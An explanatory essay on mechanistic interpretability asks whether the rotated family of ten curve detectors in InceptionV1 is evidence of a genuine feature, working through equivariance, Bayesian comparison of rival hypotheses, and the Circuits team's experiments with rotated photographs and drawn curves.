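# Equivariance across orientations as evidence for genuine features in neural networks

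## What is a rotated family of detectors, and what would make its feature genuine?

Neural networks trained to classify photographs often contain rotated families, which are groups of internal detectors that respond to the same visual pattern at different angles. One detector fires for an arc that opens upwards, another for the same arc tilted slightly, and so on around the circle. Nobody designs these families; they form during training. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, have taken them as a sign that the detectors respond to something real in the image and are not a fluke or a misreading. The best-known example is a set of ten curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier built at Google.

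### Units, layers and InceptionV1

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and, in InceptionV1, replaces any negative total with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the last layer gives mostly right answers on a large set of labelled examples, but nobody specifies what the activations in between should represent.

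In a convolutional network, the weights are arranged in small grids called filters. The network slides each filter across the image and computes one number at every position, producing a map of numbers that are high where the local patch matches the filter and low elsewhere. Each map is called a channel. A unit (or neuron) is one channel, meaning a single detector applied across the whole image, with one activation per position. Filters in later layers slide over the previous layer's maps instead of over pixels, so later units can respond to more complicated patterns than earlier ones.

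Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described InceptionV1 in *Going deeper with convolutions* under the name GoogLeNet. It was their entry in the 2014 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. The network has 22 layers with weights, and its curve detectors sit fairly early, in a stage usually labelled mixed3b. This stage has 480 channels, each with one activation at each of 28 × 28 positions, for a total of 376,320 activations per photograph. The curve family accounts for ten of these channels.

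### How researchers find out what a unit responds to

The simplest way to learn what a unit responds to is to look at the photographs that excite it most. But each photograph contains several things that could be responsible, so a unit that fires for clocks may be responding to the round rim, the numerals or the wall behind. Feature visualization gets around this by making a picture from scratch. As Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert explained in *Feature Visualization* (2017), one starts from random noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. Without constraints, this mostly produces fine-grained noise that excites the unit but doesn't look like anything recognizable, so researchers add constraints, which also shape the picture. A single picture can also mislead. One unit's visualization looked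 like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the three researchers generated several pictures that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur.

Some units don't detect a single feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described one in *Zoom In*, the essay that opened Circuits, a project to trace networks unit by unit. The unit, in a later layer of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs, and they found no subtle property that the three share. Such a unit is called polysemantic, and it makes the surrounding weights hard to interpret. If two connected units have five meanings each, the connection between them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings.

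The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. A layer with *n* units has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions in its activation space, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can give each feature its own direction, meaning its own mix of units, with a little crosstalk between features. Olah and Cammarata's team traced an instance in InceptionV1, where one layer has a fairly clean car detector and the next spreads the car signal thinly over units that mainly respond to dogs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect deliberately in tiny networks given five features to represent in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent nine times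 in ten, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a small second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations *x* as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here each dᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that direction is present in the input x, and b is a constant. There are more directions than units, and a penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at zero for any one input. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to the part of mixed3b that holds the curve detectors, with eight learned directions for every channel. Most work with sparse autoencoders concerns language models. By mid-2024, researchers were using them on models with billions of weights, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

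The word "feature" has several meanings. In the plainest usage, which suits curve detectors, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a unit or a direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features, namely single neurons, directions, elements of a sparse autoencoder's learned set, and parts of a circuit (a set of features plus the weights that connect them). It attributes the inconsistency to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Elhage and Hume's group considered three definitions and tentatively favoured one in which a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular, and gave the curve detector as an example of something that meets it.

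### Equivariance, and ten curve detectors

Two words describe what can happen to a network's activations when someone transforms the input. If the activations stay the same, they are invariant to the transformation. If they change in a fixed, predictable way, they are equivariant. The usual formula for equivariance is

f(gx) = g f(x)

where *x* is the input, *f* maps inputs to activations and *g* is a transformation drawn from a group, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo without leaving the set. The ten rotations by multiples of 36 degrees form a group, since any two of them add up to a third and a full turn brings everything back to the start. The arcs that these rotations make out of one arc are its orbit.

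In that formula, *g* acts on an image on the left and on a list of activations on the right, and these two actions need not be the same operation. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) therefore uses a different symbol for each. Invariance is the special case in which the action on the activations leaves them unchanged.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, applied the definition to the curve family. Take an idealised version: ten detectors, numbered in order, with preferred orientations exactly 36 degrees apart. Read off their activations at one position in the image, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that an arc at the third detector's favourite angle gives

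(0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Now rotate the image by 36 degrees about that position. The arc sits at the fourth detector's favourite angle, and the activations become

(0, 0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The rotation has permuted the ten-number vector by moving every activation one place along, and ten such rotations restore it. No single unit shows this pattern on its own. The third detector's activation, for example, dropped from 9 to 2. The largest of the ten numbers, however, is 9 both times, so it is invariant. It shows that a curve is present but not which way the curve faces.

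The permutation follows from an identity that Cohen and Welling derived for convolution. Rotating an image and then applying a filter gives the same map as applying the back-rotated filter to the original image and rotating the result. If a layer contains rotated copies of the filter, the back-rotated filter is the previous member of the family. So the fourth detector's map for the rotated image is the third detector's map for the original image, rotated. The stack of maps is equivariant, although no individual map is. In mixed3b, the filters take other units' maps as input instead of pixels, so the result also depends on how the weights line up with rotated families in earlier layers.

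The real family fits this picture only approximately, as Olah and Cammarata's team acknowledged. One trivial reason is that a 36-degree turn moves pixels off the square grid, so any program that rotates the image has to interpolate. Cohen and Welling used only quarter turns in their networks, which preserve the grid exactly. Other departures come from the network itself. The ten detectors are not evenly spaced, and *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes their coverage of the circle as coarse, with gaps. One detector may also be wired slightly differently from the rest. Finally, the idealised picture covers only multiples of 36 degrees, while curves in photographs come at every angle. A curve at an in-between angle has to partially excite two neighbouring detectors, which is one reason Fel's group thinks of the family as a set of samples from one continuous circle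 of orientations.

### What the architecture builds in and what it leaves open

Convolution guarantees equivariance to translation. It applies the same filter at every position, so shifting the image shifts the feature maps, apart from effects at the edges and some misalignment where the network downsamples. A curve detector's ability to work in both the top left and bottom right corners therefore isn't evidence that its feature is genuine, because convolution would give even a meaningless detector the same ability.

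InceptionV1 doesn't tie the weights of one curve detector to those of another, so the network learned the rotated copies in training. It could instead have learned a single curve detector, or several at haphazard angles that responded to rather different things.

A network trained on images without convolution learns the same small edge filters in its first layer at different positions, orientations and scales. Convolution builds the shifted copies into the architecture, so the network no longer has to learn them. Olah and Cammarata's team showed that the first layer of a well-trained convolutional network still contains near-copies that differ by rotation, scale and colour. Cohen and Welling designed networks that also share weights across quarter turns and reflections. In such a network, rotated families come from the design, so finding one is no more informative than finding a shifted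 copy in InceptionV1.

### Why some families repeat sooner than others

A pattern's own symmetry sets the range of angles that its family of detectors has to cover. A curve has to turn through 360 degrees before it looks the same again, because an arc that opens upwards opens downwards after 180. A straight line looks the same after 180 degrees, and a hatch texture, with two sets of strokes crossing at right angles, looks the same after 90. Ten evenly spaced line detectors would therefore be 18 degrees apart, compared with 36 for ten curve detectors, and rotating the image by 180 degrees would return the line detectors' activations to their original values. A circle looks the same at every angle, so its orbit under rotation has one member and one detector is enough.

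The period determines what counts as a deviation. Over a full turn of the stimulus, a good line detector should peak twice and a good hatch detector four times. A curve detector should peak once, so a second peak half a turn away would need an explanation.

Patterns with two unlike sides also have to turn the full 360 degrees before they repeat. High-low frequency detectors, for example, respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or coarse texture on the other, and half a turn swaps the sides. Colour contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Rotating the image by half a turn therefore has the same effect as exchanging the two hues, so orientation and colour cannot vary independently in that family.

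### What "this unit is a genuine curve detector" asserts

Researchers disagreed over whether units mean anything because the evidence was mixed. Many units fire for recognisable things, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a unit's selectivity turned out to be a poor guide to its importance for the network's task. The disagreement was also partly about words. A texture detector that happens to correlate with dogs can look identical to an actual dog detector in example photographs, and people who argued about "meaningful neurons" often had no agreed way to say which of the two they meant.

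In their 2020 study of the curve family, the Circuits researchers tried to fix this by separating four claims:

1. **Causality.** Curves themselves make the unit fire, as opposed to something that tends to accompany curves in photographs.
2. **Generality.** The unit responds to a wide variety of curves, across many radii and regardless of colour, brightness or texture.
3. **Purity.** The unit has no meaningful second function, so it is not polysemantic.
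4. **Family.** The units together cover curves at all orientations.

Some of these claims could easily be true while others are false. A unit could respond to curves for the right reason but also respond to car fronts, which would satisfy causality but not purity. Ten units could together cover every orientation even if each responded only to thin black arcs on white paper. The researchers tested the claims with several kinds of experiment, including rotated photographs and artificially drawn curves.

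The first four claims all concern the path from the image to the unit. A fifth claim is that the rest of the network uses the unit's activation as information about curves. Hu and Jiang's group stress the difference between information that is present in a system and information that the system uses. In human vision, researchers can read the category of an object from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise things. Artificial networks, too, can encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. Seeing the classifier's answers change when a unit is deleted is better evidence of use than reading information out of the unit. But it shows only that the unit matters, not that it matters *as a curve detector*. To show that, one would want to know which later units rely on it, and whether those units detect circles,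 spirals and other things made of curves.

The sixth claim is that the feature is not an artefact of the method that revealed it. The 2017 work on feature visualization found that random directions in activation space often look interpretable too, although less often than single units do. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes controls in which researchers randomise parts of the autoencoder, or the network under study, and check whether equally convincing features still appear. According to the same survey, a feature's reappearance across training runs of the autoencoder does not validate its meaning.

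A feature is fully genuine when the network itself represents it and uses it as described, and when neither chance nor the method of analysis produced it. Curve detectors meet one part of this standard better than another. Fel and Jacobs's group argue that the many separate curve features a sparse autoencoder finds in mixed3b are an artefact of the tool, which adds a new direction for each small range of orientations. The ten original units are not artefacts of this kind, because they are channels of the trained network and exist whether or not anyone analyses it. Their grouping is less secure, because people decided which units belonged together after examining hundreds of them.

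## How does the argument from a rotated family to a real feature run?

Rotation plays a smaller part in the published case for curve detectors than one might expect. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the units in mixed3b detect curves, and only the fourth compares units at different angles:

1. Feature visualization. When researchers optimise a picture to excite one of the units, they reliably get a curve.
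2. Dataset examples. The photographs that excite a unit most contain curves at its preferred angle. Photographs that excite it moderately tend to contain imperfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle.
3. Synthetic examples. The units respond to artificially drawn curves near the expected angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. Joint tuning. When someone takes a photograph that excites one unit and rotates it, that unit gradually stops firing and the unit with the next preferred angle starts.
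5. Implementation. The weights leading into the units amount to a recognisable procedure for detecting curves.
6. Use. The later units that rely on curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other things that involve curves.
7. Handwritten circuits. Someone who sets the weights by hand, following that procedure, gets detectors that behave much like the originals.

The team took several of these methods from visual neuroscience, and they thank Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 on the importance of families of neurons. They meant the list as a general toolkit for checking what a unit does, and nothing in it is specific to curves.

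They concluded from joint tuning that the units detect "rotated versions of the same thing" and together cover all 360 degrees. This leaves open what the thing is. Their glossary also separates the two questions, defining a family as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, and a meaningful feature as one that genuinely responds to a property someone could put into words. A set of units could fit the definition of a family even if everyone misdescribed what its members detect.

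Together, the seven arguments led them to a stronger but still hedged conclusion: curves cause the units to fire, each unit prefers a different angle, and any other stimuli that activate the units are rare or have weaker effects. Joint tuning alone supports only the claim about angles.

### The stronger argument, step by step

Taking a rotated family as a sign that a feature is genuine requires more than this. *Zoom In* doesn't set out the reasoning, but it goes roughly as follows:

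1. If a unit responded to arcs by accident, nothing would make the same response recur in other units at other angles.
2. In InceptionV1 the response does recur, in ten units that between them go round the circle.
3. One short description ("an arc of about this radius, at angle θ") therefore covers ten units.
4. A description that was wrong would be unlikely to fit so many units so economically, so this one probably picks out something that the network learned.

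Step 1 is plausible. Suppose ten units had come to respond to arcs by accident, each at a random angle. The chance of one landing in each of ten equal sectors of the circle is 10!/10¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,800. The real family is less evenly spaced, so its spacing is more likely to arise by chance than this figure suggests. But an explanation by accident would also have to account for why ten unrelated mixtures of responses all pick out arcs with a radius of around 60 pixels.

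People found the family by searching, so how surprising it is depends on how strict their test for "responds to arcs" was. If one accidental mixture in 1,000 could pass for an arc detector (an invented rate), we would expect about 0.5 such units among the 480 channels of mixed3b, and a family of ten would be very surprising. If one in 50 could pass, we would expect nearly ten. Joint tuning doesn't establish how strict the test was.

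Step 3 has more mathematics behind it than its wording suggests. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, split the fit between an explanation E and a set of observations x₁, …, xₙ into two parts:

log p(x | E) = Σ log p(xᵢ | E) + log [ p(x | E) / Π p(xᵢ | E) ]

The first part, descriptiveness, measures how well E predicts each observation in isolation. The second, co-explanation, measures how much better E predicts all the observations together than it would if they were independent. Here there are ten observations, each that the network has a unit for arcs at a particular angle. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that networks like InceptionV1 learn the whole curve family one time in five and otherwise learn no curve detectors. Each observation then has a probability of 1/5, and so do all ten together. Ten independent observations would have a joint probability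 of (1/5)¹⁰, so the link between them raises the joint probability by a factor of 5⁹, or about two million. On the accident story, the units are unrelated, so co-explanation contributes nothing.

The factor of two million is not decisive, because it applies equally to any explanation on which the ten units come as a set, whether or not the set has anything to do with curves. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that the error in conspiracy theories, where everything connects to everything else, is over-rating co-explanation relative to simplicity.

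Simplicity doesn't support step 4 either. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three measures of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. A rotated family does very well on length because one template and ten angles replace ten separate descriptions, but so would a family built on any other template. The paper also recalls a case in which two teams studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and reached explanations that both looked valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms.

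The family description also makes successful predictions. If the network detects arcs at every angle, there should be detectors in the gaps between the ten units, and Gorton found directions in mixed3b that fill several of them. This is good evidence that the ten units belong to a real family, but weak evidence that they detect arcs in particular, because we would expect detectors in the same gaps if the family were built on a different template repeated at every angle.

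### Four hypotheses about the same ten units

It helps to write down what else could be true when ten units pass the rotation test.

- Curve: the units respond to curves, and the network uses them that way.
- Accident: each unit responds to an arbitrary mixture of things, and the resemblance between them is luck.
- Companion: the units respond to some other property that turns whenever a curve turns.
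- By-product: the rotated copies come from symmetry in the training images or in the method of analysis, and there is no genuine curve feature behind them.

The companion hypothesis is more plausible than it sounds. Olah and colleagues report in *Zoom In* that the curve detectors are slightly excited by short lines perpendicular to the curve, and that they prefer the two sides of the curve to differ in colour. Photographs of clock faces, which have tick marks all the way round the rim, are among those that excite one of the detectors most. If the units were really tick-mark detectors, rotating the photograph of a clock would turn the ticks along with the rim, and activity would pass from each unit to its neighbour exactly as it does for curves. Rotation does count against some companions, such as numerals. These are nearly always upright in photographs, so training would be unlikely to produce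 detectors for them at ten angles.

A rotated family could also be a by-product of the images or the analysis. Photographs contain many patterns at every angle, so a network might learn rotated copies of whatever it learns, useful or not. Some analysis tools also have symmetry built in. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) presents a tool whose training uses transformed copies of each image and which sorts features into families automatically. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents another, which represents the effect of a transformation on the activations as a separate linear map. Such tools played no part in finding the ten original units, so the worry for those units is mainly about the images.

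Bayes' rule shows how finding the rotated family changes the probabilities of these four hypotheses. The numbers below are invented. The second column gives the probability of each hypothesis before looking for a rotated family, and the third gives the probability of finding a family like this one if the hypothesis is true.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of such a family | After |
|---|---|---|---|
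| Curve | 30% | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| Accident | 50% | 0.0001 | 0.02% |
| Companion | 15% | 0.4 | 25% |
| By-product | 5% | 0.6 | 12.5% |

Each entry in the last column is the product of the two numbers in its row, divided by the sum of the four products, 0.24005. The curve hypothesis has doubled in probability, and people understandably find a rotated family convincing. Nearly all of the gain comes from the drop in the probability of the accident hypothesis, since the evidence favours the curve hypothesis over it by 5,000 to 1. The ratio is only 1.25 to 1 against the companion hypothesis. It is slightly below 1 against the by-product hypothesis, so the family slightly favours that hypothesis over the curve hypothesis. Both rivals have also become more probable, because the probability lost by the accident hypothesis is divided among the other three.

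Every number in the table is debatable. Someone who thinks that symmetric images rarely produce empty families would put 0.1 in the last row instead of 0.6, and the by-product hypothesis would end up at under 3%. But even with different numbers, finding a rotated family would probably be weak evidence against the units detecting tick marks, since we would expect to find one if they did.

### Symmetry carries a description without certifying it

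There is a logical point underneath the numbers. Write r₁(x) for the first unit's response to an image x, and let g be a rotation by one step. If the family is exactly equivariant, the second unit responds to the rotated image as the first did to the original:

r₂(gx) = r₁(x)

If the first unit fires exactly when some property P is present at angle 0, then the second unit, a rotated copy of the first, fires exactly when P is present one step further round, and so on for all ten. This holds whatever P is, so "curve" is either the right description of all ten units or wrong for all of them in the same way.

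In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues compare a family to a function that turns up many times in a computer program. Once a programmer notices the copies, the function needs to be understood only once. This is a real saving, and the comparison also brings out the risk, since a programmer who misreads the function has misread it everywhere. (The saving is also imperfect, since even a correct description of one unit won't quite fit a neighbour with slightly different wiring.)

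The high-low frequency detectors, which respond to a change from fine to coarse texture, show how a slightly wrong description of a feature could pass the rotation test. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of them in mixed3a, the stage before mixed3b. They often fire at the edge of an object, where a sharp foreground meets a blurred background, so "boundary detector" would be a natural name. An object's edge turns with the photograph just as the change in texture does, so the fifteen units cover the full circle of orientations under either description. The evidence against "boundary detector" came from photographs in which the texture changes but no object ends, such as one of an MP3 player with brushed metal next to a shiny screen.

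The same is true of units that come in mirrored pairs instead of rotated families. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah asks whether a certain unit detects dog heads, only snouts anywhere within a large area, or a kind of fur found only on heads. Finding a mirror-image partner would not help decide between these, because heads, snouts and fur all flip when an image is mirrored. Olah relied on feature visualization, which produced a snout, eyes and fur arranged like a head.

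This is also why ten members don't amount to ten pieces of evidence about what the family detects. In the invented example, the family favoured curves over companions by 1.25 to 1. Treating each unit's tuning as a separate observation with that ratio would mean multiplying ten of them together, which gives about 9 to 1. Wojtowicz and DeDeo call this mistake correlation neglect. If one unit detects tick marks, its rotated copies will too, so the other nine add almost no evidence on this question. Fel and colleagues fitted a single multi-dimensional feature that stays active for curves at every angle, which makes the double counting look worse. If the network represents curves that way, the ten recurrences in step 2 are closer to one recurrence.

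Olah and colleagues have one piece of evidence from symmetry that goes further. They trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 and forced half of its units to have 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was terrible, but it learned counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including curve detectors and detectors for the way fur parts. They count this as a successful prediction and as some protection against fooling themselves. The design guaranteed the copies but not the template, so finding the same template again makes an accident even less likely. It still doesn't show that "curve" is the right name for the template, because Olah and colleagues matched the two sets of units by what the units appeared to detect.

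### How independent are the seven arguments?

The obvious reply is that joint tuning was never meant to be sufficient on its own. It was one of seven arguments, and the other six are meant to establish that the feature being rotated is a curve. That is fair, but the question then is how much the seven arguments add to one another.

*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) explains when the strengths of separate pieces of evidence can be combined. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. We can multiply the ratios of two tests if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, the result of one test gives no further information about the result of the other. Tests that share a doubtful assumption don't meet this condition. In the 1950s and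 1960s, cell biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They had seen it with both electron and light microscopes, in samples preserved in several ways, and biochemists went on to purify it and look for its function. Partly because of new ways of preserving bacteria, most scientists now think the mesosome was an artefact.

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach objects that independence is too strict a requirement, since good experiments often share most of their weaknesses. When Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827, he tried pollen from other plants and then powdered minerals. Nearly everything about the set-up stayed the same, but the minerals weren't alive, so their motion ruled out a vital force as the cause. On this view, a new test matters if it removes a rival explanation that the earlier tests had left standing. Harris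 (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of this account when the tests are models instead of experiments, but the account suits the curve detectors well.

By Schupbach's standard, joint tuning adds little to dataset examples in showing whether the neurons detect curves or things that appear with curves, because it starts from the same photographs. If many of those photographs contain clocks, so do the rotated versions. Feature visualization adds more because it doesn't start from a photograph, but its images show short perpendicular lines as well as curves.

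Synthetic examples make the biggest difference. A plain drawn arc has no ticks, spokes or fur. Suppose that the units fire strongly for such arcs, and that the chance of this is 0.9 on the curve hypothesis, 0.1 on the companion hypothesis and 0.3 on the by-product hypothesis (these numbers are also invented). Starting from the last column of the table, and assuming that the two tests are independent in Stegenga and Menon's sense, the curve hypothesis rises from 62.5% to 90%. The companion hypothesis falls from 25% to 4%, and the by-product hypothesis from 12.5% to 6%. No amount of rotating photographs could have done this. Symmetry then becomes useful again, because what we learn about one unit from the drawing also applies to the others, to the extent that they really are copies.

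The three arguments from circuits concern weights instead of responses, but they are not entirely separate from the other evidence. To read a procedure off the weights, one has to know what the units in the previous layer detect, and the curve detectors get most of their input from simpler curve detectors and line detectors. If researchers had mistaken tick-mark detectors for curve detectors in both layers, the weights between them would still have looked sensible. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, accepts this, comparing the pictures that stand for units to the names of variables in a program. Anyone who doubts a unit's label has to check the units it depends on, and then the units before those. This is a lot of work, but it ends at the first layer, whose weights connect directly to pixels.

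The handwritten circuit also overlaps with the third argument, because *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares the handmade detectors with the originals by showing both of them drawn curves, the same kind of stimulus used in that argument. All seven arguments also come from one group of researchers, who decided what counted as a curve. Claveau and Grenier discuss some Bayesian models in which varied evidence can confirm a hypothesis less than uniform evidence does. In one of these models, that happens only when the sources are very likely to be unreliable. So a sceptic who distrusts all interpretability methods has less reason than others to be persuaded by the fact that there are seven arguments.

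When asked in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* how researchers know they aren't fooling themselves, Olah describes rebuilding the curve detectors by hand and editing circuits to see what changes. He doesn't appeal to symmetry. When the team removed a unit for right-facing dog heads and necks, the network began to misclassify right-facing animals.

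## What did the experiments on curve detectors find?

Most of the evidence about the curve family comes from the 2020 study in which the Circuits researchers made separate claims about causality, generality, purity and family. They expected to spend a week on the ten units but spent months. Some tests were so laborious that they ran them on only one unit, channel 379 of mixed3b, which they call 3b:379. Extending those results to the other nine units depends on the test with rotated photographs.

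### Rotated photographs

In the joint tuning test, each unit's activation formed a roughly bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation. The bumps overlapped, so one unit's activation rose as its neighbour's fell.

The overlap matters because most curves in photographs lie between two preferred angles. Suppose that a unit's response to a curve at angle θ, as a fraction of its maximum, is

r(θ) = exp(−(θ − θ₀)² / 2σ²)

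where θ₀ is the unit's preferred angle and σ sets the width of the bump. Take σ to be 20 degrees (an invented figure) and put two neighbouring units 36 degrees apart. A curve exactly halfway between them excites both to 67% of their maximum. A curve a quarter of the way across excites the nearer unit to 90% and the farther one to 40%. Later layers could therefore work out a curve's angle from the ratio of two activations, even if no unit prefers that angle.

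### Drawn curves

The researchers wrote a program to draw curves because a photograph is easy to rotate, but the radius of a curve in it is hard to change. This followed similar experiments on curve-detecting neurons in animals. They varied the orientation and curvature of the drawings and recorded the activation for each combination.

The best drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average over the photographs. The positive activations of 3b:379 fall off exponentially, so extreme values are less rare than they would be under a bell curve, where one this high would practically never occur. It is still a very large response to a bare arc, and it is the strongest evidence against the idea that the units detect tick marks. The units also responded similarly whether or not the shapes were filled in or coloured, which supports the claim of generality.

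The units responded strongly to a wider range of orientations when the curve was tighter, so their strong responses formed a triangle when plotted against orientation and curvature. This is because an arc of length *L* and radius *r* turns through *L/r* radians. An arc 60 pixels long turns through 57 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels, but only 29 degrees if its radius is 120. A full circle contains every orientation, and a tighter arc contains more of them than a gentler arc of the same length, so it is more likely to include one that matches the unit's preferred orientation.

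However, the triangles broke up into thin wisps, because a change in orientation or curvature that a person would barely notice could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers call the curve detectors fragile. They found the same problem in the edge detectors of the network's second layer, so it starts before the curve detectors.

This fragility complicates the claim of equivariance, because the equation f(gx) = g f(x) has to hold for each image, not just on average. If rotating the stimulus slightly can change a unit's activation so much, two units are exact copies only if their wisps fall in corresponding places. The smooth bumps from rotated photographs are good evidence that the units share a broad preference, but much weaker evidence that their finer behaviour matches.

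### Angles and straight edges

Because the units respond to curves of different radii, they may also respond to any shape with a stroke at the right angle, not just arcs. A straight edge is a curve of infinite radius, and the units do respond partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations.

The researchers tested this with drawings of two straight strokes meeting at a corner. The strong responses formed two bands, one for each stroke, at the orientations where that stroke lined up with the tangent of the unit's preferred curve. The activation was highest where the bands met, which is where the whole angle looks most like the preferred curve. If the unit detected only single strokes, the bands should have been about equally strong along their whole length. When the researchers rounded off the corner in stages, the peak grew stronger at each stage, and the two bands gradually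 filled in to form the triangle seen with smooth arcs.

An edge excites the unit a little, a well-placed angle excites it more, and a smooth arc excites it most. This is the order one would expect from a curve detector, if the term means a unit that responds most strongly to curves rather than only to curves. The researchers chose angles as a good test case, but acknowledged that they could not systematically draw every possible shape.

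### What excites the unit in photographs

Drawings show what a unit can respond to, but not what usually activates it in photographs, so the researchers examined the activations of 3b:379 across ImageNet, the photographs used to train InceptionV1. They used the values from just before the network sets negatives to zero, since these also show what suppresses the unit. The average was about −200, and the unit fired in only 11% of cases.

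| Value before negatives become zero | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves that resemble the unit's feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or slightly off-angle |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

In the last row, a curve at the wrong angle suppresses the unit more than an image with no curve does, so the unit responds to a curve's direction and not just to curviness.

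One of the researchers then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves (more than 45 degrees from the unit's preferred orientation) and unrelated images. The sample included a fixed number of images from each activation band of width 100, because a random sample would have contained hardly any strong activations. The four groups had clearly different activations, and nearly all the images that strongly activated the unit contained a curve in its preferred orientation.

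Most of the images labelled as curves fell in the range where the unit fired weakly or not at all. This is partly a matter of base rates, because weak or absent responses are far more common than strong ones. Suppose the unit fires strongly in 0.1% of cases, always for a curve, and is silent in 89%. If just one in 100 of the silent cases is labelled "curve", rightly or by mistake, there will be about nine images labelled "curve" that get no response for every strong response. The researchers blamed the rarity of clear curves and errors in their own labels, so they did not report what share of all curves the unit catches. The experiment is therefore a good guide to how far a strong activation can be trusted, but a poor one to how many curves the unit misses.

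The researchers also measured how much of the unit's total output comes from curves. Counting images would give too much weight to the many faint activations, so they multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs. On this measure, an activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 cases counts as much as an activation of 50 that occurs once in 100. Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the unit's expected activation.

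The remaining 45% is a lot for a unit that is supposed to have no meaningful second function. The researchers attributed this to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the unit by mistake. To check, they traced the activation back to the previous layer by multiplying each earlier unit's activation by the weight connecting it to 3b:379. They then generated a picture that would excite the earlier units in proportion to these products. For many of the photographs without a curve label, the picture revealed a faint curve. The labeller had found such curves hard to judge, partly because staring at hundreds of arcs produces afterimages. The researchers concluded that the unit might be better than a person at spotting these curves.

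This may be right, but the check is partly circular. The strongest inputs to 3b:379 come from simpler curve and line detectors, so a picture built from those inputs is likely to show curves and lines whatever was in the photograph. The picture can show that the earlier curve detectors caused the unit to fire, but not that they were correct. A fairer test would give the disputed photographs to several new labellers, mixed with others that did not activate the unit.

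Feature visualization provides some independent support for purity. The researchers generated sets of pictures that excite the curve units, rewarding differences between the pictures in each set, and still got curves every time. If the units responded about as strongly to something else, it should have appeared in some of the pictures. But this method could miss a second function that produces only weak activations, and most of the unexplained 45% is probably in weak activations.

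### The perpendicular lines

All of these pictures also contain the short lines perpendicular to the curve that made tick marks a plausible rival explanation. The researchers call this effect combing, and they could not settle on a reason for it. The network may have learned it because many curves in photographs have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock. Combing might help later layers detect fur, or the lines might contrast more strongly with the curve than a plain background does. They also suggested that combing might have no purpose and be a side effect of a convenient way to wire a curve detector.

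Combing also appears in line detectors, and in curve detectors from networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. There is a hint of it in animals too. A team searching for the best stimulus for one neuron in a macaque's visual cortex arrived at a circular shape with lines sticking out of it.

The drawn arcs show that perpendicular lines are not necessary for a strong response, but the lines do affect how the units respond to an image. The researchers built a prototype that used the curve family to trace curves in photographs, and its tracings included unwanted lines branching off at right angles. "Curve detector" is therefore a good description with a known error. Rotating a photograph from one detector's preferred orientation to the next would not reveal the error, because this sensitivity to perpendicular lines, called combing, occurs across the curve detectors.

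### Curve detectors in other layers

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, the third of which is mixed3b. To compare them, the researchers made a polar plot of each unit's responses to drawn curves, where direction shows the angle of the curve and distance from the centre shows the strength of the response. A good curve detector responds mainly to curves near one angle, so its plot has a single petal.

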